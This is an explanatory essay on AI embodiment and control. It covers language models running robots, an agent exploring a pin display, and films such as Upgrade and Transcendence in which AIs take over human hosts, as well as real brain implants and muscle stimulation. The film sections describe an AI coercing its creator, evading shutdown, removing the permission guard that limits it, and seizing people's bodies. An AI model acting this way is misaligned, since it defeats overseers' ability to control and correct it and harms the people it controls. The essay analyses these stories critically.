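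These successes came from models that learned from movement, so Brooks could accept all of them and still be right about language. A simulated contest from October gives his view some support. The outlet 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

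But one case from the same contest doesn't fit his view well. A language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The robot's hands were already good enough, but the model lacked the fact that a pot should be held by its handles. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, a simple pointer raised one model's success with a robot arm from 6% to 32% by showing it what lay under a chosen spot and how far away it was. This also gave the model more information without changing the hand.

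So "in any way" looks too strong. Dexterity is still a serious obstacle when parts fit tightly or objects bend, as laundry and bin bags do, but some apparent clumsiness comes from misjudging where things are or how to hold them. General models are also improving at fine work. On the precision tasks that Playground tracks, the leading system made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, and then its odds of outscoring the older system rose 21-fold in three months. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models specifically for robots, though this can't be confirmed from public results. If so, the distinction between a language model and a VLA may be disappearing.

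If every new skill takes hundreds of human demonstrations, a hostile machine would need people, willing or deceived, to teach its robot bodies. That dependence may be weakening. 机器之心 reports that Wenli Xiao, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave GPT-6 Astra a single video of a person doing a new task, and the model then got a robot arm to do the task on its first attempt.

Delay will probably remain a problem for longer. Williams notes that Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on a robot, so a robot under its control would need a local model in case the internet connection failed. A disembodied AI that controlled its robots over the internet would be easy to interrupt.

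### Homes are harder than factories

A home lacks the order of a production line. In the examples from Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, a robot that cooks dinner would have to know whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf and which guest cannot eat gluten, and it would need a plan for when it drops the butter. Of the tests above, Butter-Bench comes closest to these conditions. The models it tested are now a year old, and today's would very likely do better, but most of what it tested was attention to other people, which the tasks with a simulated dishwasher and a bin of brackets do not require.

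A robot can also succeed at its tasks but create more work than it saves. The article that quotes Brooks describes care facilities in Japan that tried out robots over several weeks. Staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and they typically stopped using the machines within a few days. A success rate doesn't measure this extra work, so a convincing test in a home would have to measure it too.

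### An AI in a bed of moving pins

Unlike these tests, *I Gave an AI a Body* did not give the model a job. Cyrus Clarke, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, connected an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to a shape display, a table-like grid of 900 motorised pins that rise and fall to form moving surfaces. The agent could write new programs for the display and run them immediately. Clarke told it only to discover who it was through this physical form, on its own terms.

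The agent first made all the pins rise and fall slowly, like breathing. When asked why, it wrote that it wanted to exist and be present in its body. It then raised the outer ring of pins to find its edges, and later made shapes that moved towards people nearby.

The agent took 30 to 45 seconds to respond when people asked it for something specific. The pins moved almost instantly, so nearly all the delay came from the model's thinking. The agent suggested building a stock of ready-made gestures it could call up quickly, starting with six that included "yes", "no" and "fear". Roboticists handle walking in much the same way, with a slow model choosing from movements that faster software can already produce.

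The breathing resembles Samantha's wish in *Her* to feel the weight of a body, but it is poor evidence that the model had such a wish. Clarke's instruction implied that there was a self to discover and that a body was the way to discover it, and a model trained on human writing could draw on many stories for an answer. A better test would give an agent the display along with other tools and an unrelated task, and record whether it used the pins.

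## How does STEM take over its host in Upgrade?

In *Upgrade* (2018), an action film written and directed by Leigh Whannell, a small computer chip called STEM that can think for itself takes over a man rather than using a robot. Its host, a mechanic called Grey Trace, agrees to this at first.

### What Grey agrees to

The film takes place in 2046, when implants are common and cars drive themselves. Grey restores old cars and distrusts computers. He and his wife Asha deliver a car to Eron Keen, a reclusive young billionaire, who shows them his latest invention, STEM. On the way home their own car stops responding to their commands and crashes. Four men kill Asha and shoot Grey in the neck, which paralyses him from the neck down.

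Months later, Eron offers to implant STEM in Grey's spine, where it would carry signals from his brain to his limbs. According to the review site Plugged In, Grey tells him he isn't trying to restart his life and is "looking for the off switch". He has already attempted suicide, but his robotic carer stopped him. When Eron asks what Asha would have wanted, Grey gives in. He knows that the chip is experimental and should let him walk, but not that it can talk, has plans, or had him shot.

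Grey can walk within minutes of waking up. Eron then has him sign a non-disclosure agreement that requires him to pretend he is still paralysed. Secrecy makes sense for Eron because no medical authority has approved the chip, but it also cuts Grey off from almost everyone who could have advised him.

STEM first speaks to Grey while he reviews drone footage of the murder. According to the film-explanation site This Is Barry, it points out a tattoo on one attacker, asks to use Grey's arm, and draws the symbol with it. STEM controls the arm for a few seconds, and the drawing gives Grey a real clue. When Grey starts to call Cortez, the detective on the case, STEM warns that she will want to know how he found out. He can't tell her without breaking the agreement, so he goes to the attacker's house himself.

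The man, Serk, comes home and starts strangling Grey. STEM says, "I need your permission to operate independently" (quoted in GamesRadar's *Upgrade review*), and Grey manages to say yes. He knows by now that STEM can move him, but he has never seen it fight, and he sets no limit on what it may do. STEM kills Serk with a kitchen knife. When it then tells Grey that he has full control again, he vomits.

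The next time Grey gives STEM control, he has a better idea of what he is agreeing to. When three men corner him at a bar called Old Bones, he lets STEM beat them. One of them, Tolan, took part in the attack on Asha but refuses to give the leader's name. STEM tells Grey to look away and tortures Tolan, who gives the name and dies. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously* (2018) compares STEM to an abusive friend who makes Grey feel powerful one minute and leaves him with something terrible to hide the next. The comparison fits because each killing gives Grey another reason to avoid the police and leaves him with only STEM to talk to about it.

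STEM then says that Eron is trying to shut it down remotely, which would paralyse Grey again, and directs him to a hacker called Jamie. His legs fail on her stairs and he has to crawl. Jamie removes the "input guard", the part of STEM's programming that stops it from acting without permission. Grey knows he will be paralysed if she doesn't help, but he doesn't seem to know that the guard is why STEM has been asking his permission. Each time he gave permission before, STEM returned control of his body within a few minutes, but removing the guard gives it permission that he cannot withdraw.

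At home, Grey wants to give up the hunt, but STEM answers that Fisk, the gang's leader, will come and kill them both. "I no longer need your permission to act," it adds, as quoted by Gone With The Twins, and it sets off in his body. Grey still helps in the fight that follows. Fisk also has implants and fights faster than STEM can, until Grey taunts him about the death of his brother, Serk. Fisk loses his concentration and STEM kills him.

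Messages on Fisk's phone lead Grey to Eron, who confesses that STEM planned everything. STEM then uses Grey's body to kill Eron and turns on Cortez, who has followed them. Grey fights for control, stabs himself through the hand and seems to shoot himself. The Flat Hat's *‘Upgrade’* quotes STEM's earlier warning to him against resisting: "You have a fragile human mind. If you push against me, it will break." Grey wakes up in hospital, able to move, with Asha beside him, but he is dreaming. STEM explains to Cortez that his mind has broken, then kills her and walks off in his body.

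For more than half the film, the permission rule works as Eron designed it, and STEM never seizes Grey's body while the rule is in place. But STEM chooses when Grey has to answer, and if he refused, he would nearly always lose his life, his legs or his revenge. Another weakness is that Grey can have the rule removed without understanding what it does.

Whannell told the Los Angeles Times in *‘Upgrade’ director Leigh Whannell brings sci-fi action thrills to our tech-obsessed times* (2018) that he was interested in technology inside people and in how "we invite it willingly". He similarly told Time Out that he worries less about artificial intelligence than about how much of themselves people give to their devices. His plot is darker than either remark, because Grey invites the chip in only after it has arranged for him to need it.

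### The same events from STEM's side

STEM's plan starts long before Grey meets Eron. Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* infers that STEM has been coercing Eron for years while helping him build his company. Through Eron, STEM hires Fisk's gang to kill Asha and paralyse Grey. This Is Barry adds that STEM took over the couple's car, which is plausible because STEM later crashes another self-driving car into Cortez's. According to Birth.Movies.Death, STEM also tells Eron what to say when he visits Grey with his offer.

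Den of Geek lists three things STEM gains from the hunt for Asha's killers. The hunt breaks Grey's mind, removes the men who could be traced back to Eron, and ends with the death of Eron, the only person who could build another STEM. Grey thinks he is solving a murder, but he is killing the witnesses to it, which explains why Tolan has to die when he is already helpless.

This Is Barry also suggests that STEM picked Grey because he has no implants that might interfere, and because he loves his wife, so her death would do him the most damage. This explanation is partly guesswork, though it fits the ending.

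The review *It Came From The Cineplex* (2018) objects that the takeover could not have started. Before the operation, STEM is a chip that cannot move and, the reviewer thinks, cannot speak. If it had threatened Eron, he could have dropped it on the floor and stepped on it.

Part of this objection is weak. STEM didn't need limbs to blackmail Eron, and it evidently had a way to reach both him and the car. It could have started by being useful to him. Eron's fortune rested on the chip's ideas, so he had a strong reason to keep it running, and once he had hired killers for it, he also had a reason to keep quiet. But the film never shows what STEM held over him, and the point about stepping on the chip stands. Den of Geek similarly asks why Eron didn't break the chip "accidentally" on the operating table. He would have needed to believe that STEM could still hurt him afterwards, perhaps through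 a copy or a message timed for release, but the script mentions nothing like that.

Den of Geek also asks why STEM needed Grey's permission at all, if it could have ordered Eron to leave the guard out. Eron may have been less obedient than he later claims. He tells Grey to stop investigating and apparently tries to shut STEM down, so the guard may have been the one protection he managed to keep.

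The shutdown seems more likely to be a real attempt by Eron than something STEM staged to frighten Grey into visiting the hacker. Grey's only evidence that Eron is responsible is STEM's word and the failure of limbs that STEM operates. But the reboot leaves Grey lying helpless for several minutes while Fisk and another man come to kill him, and STEM would have died with him.

### Why would STEM want a body?

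Before it has a host, STEM makes a billionaire, Eron, work for it, has a woman killed and her husband, Grey, paralysed, crashes a car and gets surgeons to operate. Almost any practical aim would be easier to reach by continuing to work through Eron, who has money, staff and a laboratory, than by taking over Grey, who has a car workshop and a detective watching him.

A host gives STEM some practical advantages. Eron could switch STEM off or confess, as he eventually does, but a host whose mind has retreated into a dream can do neither. Grey also has a strong alibi because people believe he is paralyzed. When Cortez questions him about footage of his wheelchair near Serk's house, he asks whether she seriously suspects a quadriplegic.

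These advantages don't outweigh the drawbacks. STEM gives up its hold on Eron's company and moves into a single body that needs food and sleep and can be shot. It also kills the one man who could make it another chip. If safety were its only goal, it would have made more sense to control several billionaires through fear.

In the film, STEM takes over its host because it wants to become human. Chicago Film's *Leigh Whannell Upgrade-s Movie Season with Inventive New Picture that Bests Hollywood* (2018) describes it as a supercomputer with that wish. STEM's motive is therefore close to Samantha's in *Her*, though STEM behaves much more like the computer in *The Invisible Boy*.

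How Whannell wrote the film helps explain the mismatch. In Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments* (2018), he says he began with the image of a quadriplegic controlled by a computer and worked backwards, asking himself, "What does the computer want?" He therefore had to find a motive that fit the host he already had. This makes *Upgrade* poor evidence that a clever machine would need a human body. If anything, its first half hour suggests that a machine could do without one if it had a single rich, frightened helper.

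### How the film shows who is moving

Whannell needed the audience to see at a glance whether Grey or STEM was in charge. According to The Conversation, earlier films about human-robot hybrids often made a spectacle of the robot body, while *Upgrade* hides the machinery inside the man. Viewers therefore have to tell who is in control almost entirely from how the actor, Logan Marshall-Green, moves.

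Whannell asked Marshall-Green to make his head and body do different things. Marshall-Green calls the result an emotional head on a physical stick in Gingold's *Exclusive “UPGRADE” Interview, Pt. 2* (2018). He worked out the movements in his back garden, sent Whannell videos, and then trained with a movement coach from Cirque du Soleil. They aimed for supple, efficient movement, "more bamboo", rather than the stiff walk of a film robot. Before takes, he tickled his face to relax it so that it would not show the effort of the fight. In the fight with Serk, Marshall-Green's eyes widen as he watches what his hands are doing. Whannell had written the scene to be brutal and realized it was funny only when he watched the footage.

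Between fights, Grey's posture shows how his body has changed. He slouches at the start of the film, is still while paralysed, and stands perfectly straight once STEM is holding him up.

The camerawork also conveys STEM's control over Grey's body. Whannell told The Spool in *Upgrade’s Leigh Whannell on Crafting the Futuristic World* (2018) that the cinematographer, Stefan Duscio, had used a camera that locked onto a phone strapped to a performer. For *Upgrade*, they hid the phone under Marshall-Green's clothes, and the camera followed his centre of gravity, as Whannell explained in The Austin Chronicle's *Leigh Whannell Gets an Upgrade* (2018). When STEM throws Grey's body sideways, the picture tips with him, so he stays fixed in the frame while the room swings around him. Because people normally see the world hold still as they move through it, this reversal makes Grey look like a passenger.

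Simon Maiden performed STEM's voice live as well, speaking from another room through an earpiece that doubled as Grey's telephone, so the two actors could interrupt each other. Whannell wanted a voice as pleasant as a home assistant's with something sociopathic underneath. The pleasantness matters to the plot because STEM has to ask Grey for things for most of the film.

### Hosts in *The Matrix*, *Star Trek* and *M3GAN 2.0*

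Three other stories put a machine mind inside a person, and none of the hosts gets as much say as Grey does.

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), a rogue program called Smith takes over a human body. He starts in a simulated world where most of humanity lives without knowing it, and he can copy himself over anyone he meets there. He does this to Bane, a crewman from a rebel ship whose body is lying in the real world with a cable in his skull. Smith then leaves the simulation by the telephone line that the rebels use to return to their bodies, and wakes up in Bane's body.

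Smith has a much better practical reason than STEM to take a human host. He wants to kill Neo, the hero, who also has a body in the real world. As an outcast, Smith can't command the machines' robots, so Bane is his only way out of the simulation. Bane is also a trusted crewman, and Smith uses that trust to wreck a defence of the last human city from within. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), he hides aboard Neo's ship and blinds Neo, who then kills him. Smith doesn't enjoy having a body, and complains that it stinks and that he can hardly think inside it.

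A host usually needs surgery, but the machines had already put sockets in people's heads while growing them. Earlier in the trilogy, these sockets are used to load skills such as kung fu into a brain in seconds. Loading an entire personality is a much bigger step, and the films never explain how a human brain could hold a program like Smith.

In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019), an AI called Control assesses threats for Section 31, a secret intelligence organisation. Control wants an enormous archive of alien data, carried by the starship *Discovery*, that would make it fully conscious. Control injects Leland, a Section 31 commander, with microscopic robots that take over his body. It does not seek his consent at any stage.

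Control can already fly ships and send messages, and it has impersonated dead admirals with holograms. But *Discovery*'s crew have seen through the holograms, so a solid body with Leland's face and rank is useful. Officers who would never obey Control take orders from Leland, at least until his colleagues notice that he has changed. The plot is weak at the end, when the former emperor Philippa Georgiou traps and destroys Leland's body and Control's whole fleet stops working. A program that can run a fleet has no obvious reason to keep its only working copy in one man, but the writers seem to have needed something that Georgiou could fight.

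In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a human rather than an AI wants a host. Christian, an anti-AI campaigner, has secretly been controlling the military android AMELIA. When the engineer Gemma refuses to help him, he orders a neural implant to make her obey. But M3GAN has uploaded itself into the implant before Christian shuts down its robot body, and it helps Gemma escape. M3GAN leaves Gemma and returns to its robot body as soon as it can, whereas STEM would never give up Grey.

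Gemma doesn't consent to the chip, just as Leland doesn't consent to the robots in his blood, and she is lucky in who turns out to be inside it. The film also spends little time on the practical side. A mind that needed a server or a robot to run on now fits in an implant, and Gemma is up and walking almost immediately after the operation.

Bane and Leland, like the controlled scientists in *The Invisible Boy*, are valuable mainly because of who other people think they are. No robot in these stories could pass for a particular trusted person. For a machine that wants to get past guards or give orders, a host's identity is a better reason to take them over than their hands, though the disguise works only while the host's friends suspect nothing.

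## Could an implant or electrodes let software move a real person?

Computers can already use electric current to move a paralysed person's legs or hand, but in nearly every case the system is designed to carry out what the person intends. STEM, the chip in *Upgrade*, also starts by relaying Grey's intentions past his injury, but later it uses the same connection to move him as it likes.

A neural interface can read signals from the nervous system, send signals into it, or do both. When it reads, electrodes record the brain's electrical activity and software works out what the person is trying to do, such as lift the left foot. Engineers call a device that does this a brain–computer interface. When it stimulates, it sends small currents into the brain, spinal cord, nerves or muscles to cause a movement or a sensation.

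STEM reads Grey's brain signals precisely enough for him to walk within minutes of waking up, and it stimulates his body precisely enough to win a knife fight. Taking him over depends mostly on the stimulation, since software ignoring a host's wishes would have little need to read them.

### A bridge from the brain to the legs

Lorach, Galvez and colleagues (2023), in *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, combined recording from the brain with stimulating the spinal cord in one man. The man, aged 38, had damaged the spinal cord in his neck in a cycling accident ten years earlier. The nerve cells in his lower back that drive the legs still worked, but too few of the brain's signals reached them.

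Surgeons in Lausanne replaced two discs of the man's skull, each five centimetres across, with titanium implants. Each implant holds 64 electrodes against the membrane around the brain, over the area that controls movement. A headset powers the implants and receives their signals by radio, and a portable computer estimates which joint he is trying to move and how far. The computer adjusts a stimulator in his abdomen, which sends current through 16 electrodes over the lower spinal cord. The current excites groups of nerve cells that bend or straighten the hip, knee or ankle.

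Lying down, he learned to control his hip muscles with 97% accuracy in under two minutes. When the computer had to distinguish between rest and attempts to move each of six joints, accuracy fell to 74%, compared with 14% for guessing. It also took about 1.1 seconds to recognise each attempt. For walking, the computer had fewer movements to distinguish, and with crutches he could start and stop when he chose, climb stairs, and get up and down a steep ramp twice as fast as without stimulation. At first he could not take a step with the system off. After 40 training sessions he could walk on crutches without it, probably because practice had strengthened the surviving connections between his brain and legs.

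He was a favourable case because his spinal cord was partly intact and he had already practised with stimulation for years. The computer updated its commands only about three times a second, far too slowly to keep a legged robot upright, so he also relied on his own reflexes, remaining muscle control and crutches to stay on his feet.

An older method from the same group is closer to what STEM does. Before adding the brain implants, the researchers used pre-programmed sequences of stimulation to get paralysed people to stand and step. The software supplied the pattern of the walk, and the person only triggered it, for example by raising a heel. But people had trouble adapting to changes in the ground, and walking this way did not feel completely natural to them.

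### Implants in 2026

Reading brain signals has advanced further than stimulation. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, a 2026 paper in Nature Neuroscience, two people with paralysis typed by attempting to move their fingers on a keyboard. They reached up to 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, and the system could learn from as few as 30 practice sentences. Implants are also starting to be used outside research. A paralysed patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved brain-computer interface, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

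A Beijing hospital has combined brain and spinal implants much as the Lausanne team did. People's Daily Online's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes a man, under the pseudonym Zhiping, who had been unable to move his legs for years. In May 2025 he received a brain implant called Beinao-1 and a spinal stimulator in one operation. He practised by imagining lifting his legs, which controlled the stimulator and a powered frame around them. Five months later he could walk with braces and crutches. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the implants and how much from months of exercise, but the hospital has reclassified his injury from complete to incomplete. Nearly 30 people have received Beinao-1.

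Moving a hand is harder than moving a leg because grasping takes finer control than stepping. The most ambitious attempt so far is the "double neural bypass", which Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues tested on one man for more than three years (*A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, 2026). The man, Keith Thomas, is a finance professional who broke his neck diving into a shallow pool (National Geographic, *He Lost His Sense of Touch in a Spinal Cord Injury*, 2026).

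Surgeons put five small grids of electrodes into Thomas's brain, two to read intended movements and three to produce sensations of touch. Software learned to recognise when he was trying to open his hand, close it, reach or rest. Its accuracy reached 84.6%, and it kept working for five months without retraining, using only ten of the 128 electrodes available for reading movement. The system then stimulated the muscles of his forearm through pads on the skin.

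Some of those muscles did not respond, apparently because the nerves leading to them had died back as well. The team had to add a 3D-printed robotic brace that pulls Thomas's index and middle fingers closed with artificial tendons. The brace provides much of the force when he grips a cup. A separate patch on his neck, used with exercise over about 35 weeks, increased the strength of his right biceps by 86% and his left by 62%, and he can now raise his hands to his face. The patch did not help his hand muscles, and he still needs care around the clock.

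### AI that shares the controls

Brain signals are noisy, and AI can help by guessing what the user wants. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such a "copilot" on four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. The participants wore a cap of electrodes, which required no surgery. They used their brain signals to steer a cursor to eight targets, and then to make a robot arm move four blocks to marked places. The AI combined the signals from the cap with camera images of the table.

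The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives his success rate with help as 93%. He also hit cursor targets 3.9 times as fast as before, compared with 2.1 times for the participants without paralysis.

These gains are large partly because the person had few plausible goals. If someone's signals move the arm roughly left and there is only one block on that side, the AI can guess that they want that block. A cluttered kitchen offers many more possible goals, and the review lists unknown targets among the problems for future research. The copilot was moving a robot arm, so the experiment doesn't show that it could move a person's own limb.

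Thomas's system comes closer to that. When his brain signals controlled the brace directly, he squeezed objects too hard or too gently, because the signals are strongest at the start and end of a movement and carry little information about the grip in between. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore let Thomas decide when to grasp and had an AI trained in simulation regulate the force. In the test, he had to hold a hollow eggshell while keeping his grip below a set limit. He succeeded in 87% of attempts with the AI and 27% without it. He could also chat to people while using the AI.

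This is a modest form of what Grey does when he lets STEM fight for him, because the person chooses the action and the software carries it out. But the task involved only one kind of object and one level of force.

### A language model that moves the wearer's muscles

Electrical muscle stimulation requires no surgery. Pads on the skin pass current into the muscles beneath, which contract whether or not the wearer intends them to. Physiotherapists have long used the method. Earlier systems could produce only movements that someone had programmed for a particular task, but Pedro Lopes's laboratory at the University of Chicago removed that restriction by having a language model write the instructions.

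*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that moves a wearer's body by stimulating her muscles. Suppose she is abroad and cannot open a window. She asks for help aloud, and the system sends a model her request, her location and a picture from her camera glasses. The model writes a short tutorial, turns it into movements of particular limbs, and matches those to stimulations the equipment can deliver. Ordinary software then checks the result against the limits of human joints. The model once generated a 180-degree turn of the wrist, which no wrist can do, so the software had to spread the turn across the wrist, elbow and shoulder. Finally, the system announces which parts of her body it will move and waits for her to agree.

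In the main experiment, 12 people tried six tasks, including opening a childproof pill bottle and using an unfamiliar tool to take the stone out of an avocado. They succeeded in 92% of trials. In five of the tasks, the researchers deliberately put an error in the first set of instructions, such as shaking the left hand when the spray can was in the right. Participants usually noticed the error and asked the system to revise the instructions, but in 28% of those trials they worked out the task from the faulty instructions alone.

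The 92% mostly measures how well people learn from being moved, rather than how well software can control a human body. The participants aimed the tools themselves and added force where the current was too weak. Five people painted successfully with the spray can, but the researchers counted those trials as failures because the participants had not understood that they needed to shake the can first. The researchers had also generated the instructions beforehand, which takes the system about 24 seconds when it runs live.

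A simpler device followed in 2026. Min (2026) reports in *What if AI could move your hand?* that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it in 48 hours at a hackathon. The wearer has a camera on their head, and a language model chooses which finger or wrist movement to stimulate. The MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* page identifies the model as Claude. In demonstrations, the device makes people wave, play a few piano notes and form an "OK" sign. The team's slogan, on its page *We gave AI a body*, is true only briefly, while the device is moving the wearer's hand.

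### Weak, coarse and easy to resist

Skin electrodes reach muscles near the surface much better than deep ones, and they still can't produce many everyday hand movements. Somebody has to place the pads and adjust the current for each wearer. The force is also hard to judge. Guru, Nith and Lopes (2026), in *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation to Improve User’s Recall*, found that people who had felt a force through stimulation pressed significantly too hard when they tried to reproduce it.

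Stimulated muscles also tire quickly. In ordinary movement the nervous system alternates between muscle fibres, so some rest while others pull, but a current through the skin tends to activate the same fibres together every time. A machine that tried to walk someone across a city by stimulating their leg muscles would probably exhaust those muscles early in the trip.

Spinal stimulation avoids some of these problems by using the body's own circuits, but it often depends on the person's cooperation. The review *Reopening Motor Learning Windows* describes a trial in which stimulating the neck helped people move their arms years after a stroke. The current mainly made the spinal cord more responsive to commands still arriving from the brain and did little to drive the muscles directly, so it would have had little to amplify if people had not tried to move.

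A wearer can also stop the Chicago system by moving against the stimulation or saying "EMS stop". Hostile software would leave out both safeguards, just as STEM has the hacker remove the guard that makes it ask permission. But the wearer could still pull off the pads, which are much easier to remove than an implant, and his own muscles could usually overpower the contractions these systems produce at comfortable levels of current.

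### Does the movement feel like one's own?

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own movements the sense of agency, and it seems to depend heavily on timing. The man in Lausanne said that the brain–spine bridge gave him natural control of his legs. When motion sensors on his feet triggered the same stimulation, he often felt that it came at the wrong moment, and he walked worse. The current moved his legs in both cases, so the difference was whether it arrived when he meant to step.

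Besides feeling that each movement is theirs, people may also want to feel in charge of the task as a whole. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, argue that highly automated systems leave disabled users feeling less empowered, even though the systems are meant to make them independent. Their system, for robots in a shared kitchen, has three levels of automation so that users can keep meaningful control. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* is more positive about the same work, concluding that more automation can greatly reduce users' effort without making the results less accurate. They can both be right, since a tired user may be glad to let the robot make tea but still resent it if the robot always does.

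Grey knows when STEM is moving him, and he is horrified. With a good copilot, users could find it much harder to tell which movements are their own, because the help arrives at the right time and serves a goal they already have. The Chicago experiment offers a small warning. Four of the 12 participants found a purpose for movements that the researchers had meant as errors. One decided that some meaningless elbow movements were meant to help with looking through a camera's viewfinder. These participants knew that a machine was moving them, so they had not lost their sense of agency, but they were quick to assume there was a good reason for the movements.

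### How much of STEM exists?

Current technology can do part of STEM's original job. Implants can recognise a few intended movements and relay them to a paralysed person's legs or hand, but this takes months of training and usually crutches or a brace. Software can also choose a suitable movement based on a picture and a spoken request, but the wearer has to wait 24 seconds for it.

Software can move a person who has not decided to move, but only crudely. It can bend a finger, turn a wrist or move someone's legs in a stepping pattern. The people in these experiments wanted it to work, and they supplied the balance, aim and strength that the software could not.

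With present devices, Grey's paralysis would make him much harder for STEM to move well, even though it stops his brain from sending his limbs commands that oppose the chip's. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that spinal stimulation has restored useful movement only in muscles the person could still partly control. Results are a little better for legs. The review *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes three people with complete paralysis who stood and walked within a day of starting a stimulation programme. Some silent nerve fibres can survive an injury that doctors class as complete, which may partly explain that success.

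Nothing like STEM's fights exists in reality. STEM would have to coordinate Grey's whole body in fractions of a second while tracking the position of every limb. The Chicago system gets those positions from cameras and a motion-tracking suit, while STEM apparently gets them from Grey's nerves.

Someone interfering with an ordinary implant is a more realistic danger than a scheming chip. The Lausanne system's implants, headset and stimulator communicate by radio. Any device of this kind needs to reject commands from strangers, keep its current within safe limits regardless of the software's commands, and be easy for the wearer to switch off. With present equipment, interference would be far more likely to make the wearer fall over than to control where they walk.

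STEM's last act, shutting Grey's mind inside a dream, is the furthest from reality. Surgeons placed three grids in Thomas's brain to produce touch, but two produced no sensation. The third produced sensations mostly in his thumb and index finger, and these were so weak that the researchers had to stimulate several electrodes at once.

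## How does the machine in Transcendence control the people it heals?

The machine in *Transcendence* (2014) heals sick and injured people with tiny particles, and afterwards it can speak and act through them. It is an upload, a copy of a married scientist's mind that runs on a computer, so it starts out with his memories but no body. Wally Pfister directed the film from a script by Jack Paglen.

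### Evelyn's help

Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) is a terrorist group that attacks AI laboratories. One of its members shoots Will Caster, an AI researcher, with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn, also a scientist, steals the processors from their laboratory's supercomputer and copies his mind onto them with the help of their friend Max Waters. As Baum pointed out in *Film Review* (2014), RIFT's attack brings about the machine the group feared.

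Max soon suspects that the program is only imitating Will. He wants it switched off, so Evelyn sends him away. When RIFT closes in on her, she connects the machine to the internet by satellite, and Will escapes before the attackers destroy the equipment. He then makes a lot of money on the stock market, according to *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* (Prisco, 2014).

Evelyn acts as Will's proxy in the physical world, out of love. She builds him a facility in Brightwood, a remote desert town, where over two years he makes breakthroughs in medicine, energy and nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules). He later gains human hosts, and finally a body of his own. Two years is more believable than the almost instant appearance of Ultron's drones, though it is still very fast for one site to transform several sciences.

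### A transponder in the skull

The first host is Martin, a construction worker. Muggers beat him nearly to death outside the facility, Will sees it through the cameras, and Evelyn gets him inside. The particles heal his wounds and make him strong enough to lift an 800-pound object. According to Mind Matters' *Transcendence Review, Part 2* (2022), Will also puts an internet-connected transponder in Martin's skull, which lets Will take over Martin's body whenever he likes. Westfahl's *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014) likewise describes a device that the healing machines implant as they work. If the device is separate from the repair, Will could have healed Martin without it.

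Will soon uses Martin to speak to Evelyn in his own voice and to touch her. The scene resembles Isabella's visit in *Her*, except that Isabella volunteered and Will takes Martin over. It adds to Evelyn's fear that the husband she knew is gone.

A video of Martin then spreads online. In Mind Matters' account, Will lets it circulate to attract more patients, while Baum says RIFT posts it, hoping to turn the public against Will. Will cures the people who come to Brightwood for treatment, including a blind man, and links them to himself. Their enemies call them hybrids. According to TV Tropes' *Transcendence*, they can take automatic gunfire in the chest and get up in less than a minute. An FBI agent and Joseph Tagger, the Casters' former mentor, visit and conclude that Will is building an army.

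### Did the patients agree?

Martin was dying, so he could hardly have agreed to anything. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want to live. That assumption justifies closing Martin's wounds, but not giving him superhuman strength, let alone a transponder.

The later patients come by choice. Moria Reviews calls them "willing volunteers that he can physically inhabit", but they may have agreed only to the cure. From a video of a man lifting a huge weight, they could see what they stood to gain, but not who else might use their bodies. Mind Matters complains that the film never shows how the patients react to being possessed, or how parents feel as they watch Will's machines connect to their sick children. Those parents would find the treatment about as hard to refuse as Grey does in *Upgrade*.

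Will could have offered the bargain honestly, by telling the blind man that he would see again and that in return Will would borrow his body for an hour a week. Some people would accept, and it is hard to say they would be wrong. But they would need a way to end the arrangement, and the film suggests that Will's patients have none. RIFT shoots Martin, captures him and shuts him in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Without the network his particles can't heal him, and he dies. Later, when Will shuts down, the man who had been blind clutches his eyes as if he has lost his sight again. TV Tropes calls this illogical, since a repaired eye should stay repaired. But if he is meant to have gone blind again, patients who leave the network also lose the cure.

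RIFT tells Evelyn that it gave Martin back his humanity. But when he is caged and cut off from Will, Martin begs his captors to let him go so that he can survive. His plea is strong evidence against RIFT's claim to have freed him. It is weaker evidence that he accepted Will's control, because a dying man would want the connection back whatever he thought of Will.

Will doesn't seem to need control over the people he heals. Grateful patients would have worked for him without it, as TV Tropes notes, and the control is the main reason the FBI decides to attack. Doctors can adjust some real pacemakers by radio, but they can't use them to control the patient's movements. Will could have built a link that only monitored and repaired people, and he never explains why he wanted more.

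### Does the ending excuse him?

Near the end, Will releases particles into the soil, and they rise into the clouds and fall as rain. Max takes this as a plan to turn all of humanity into hybrids. Evelyn has already turned against Will, after finding out that he constantly tracks her body's signals and can tell she is growing afraid of him. She leaves, then returns with a computer virus in her blood, designed to destroy him once he uploads her mind. He meets her in a new organic body, printed to match the one he lost.

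As they die, Evelyn learns that Will was trying to fulfil her old dream of restoring the environment. The particles were cleaning the water. She says that he really is her husband, and he answers, "I always was."

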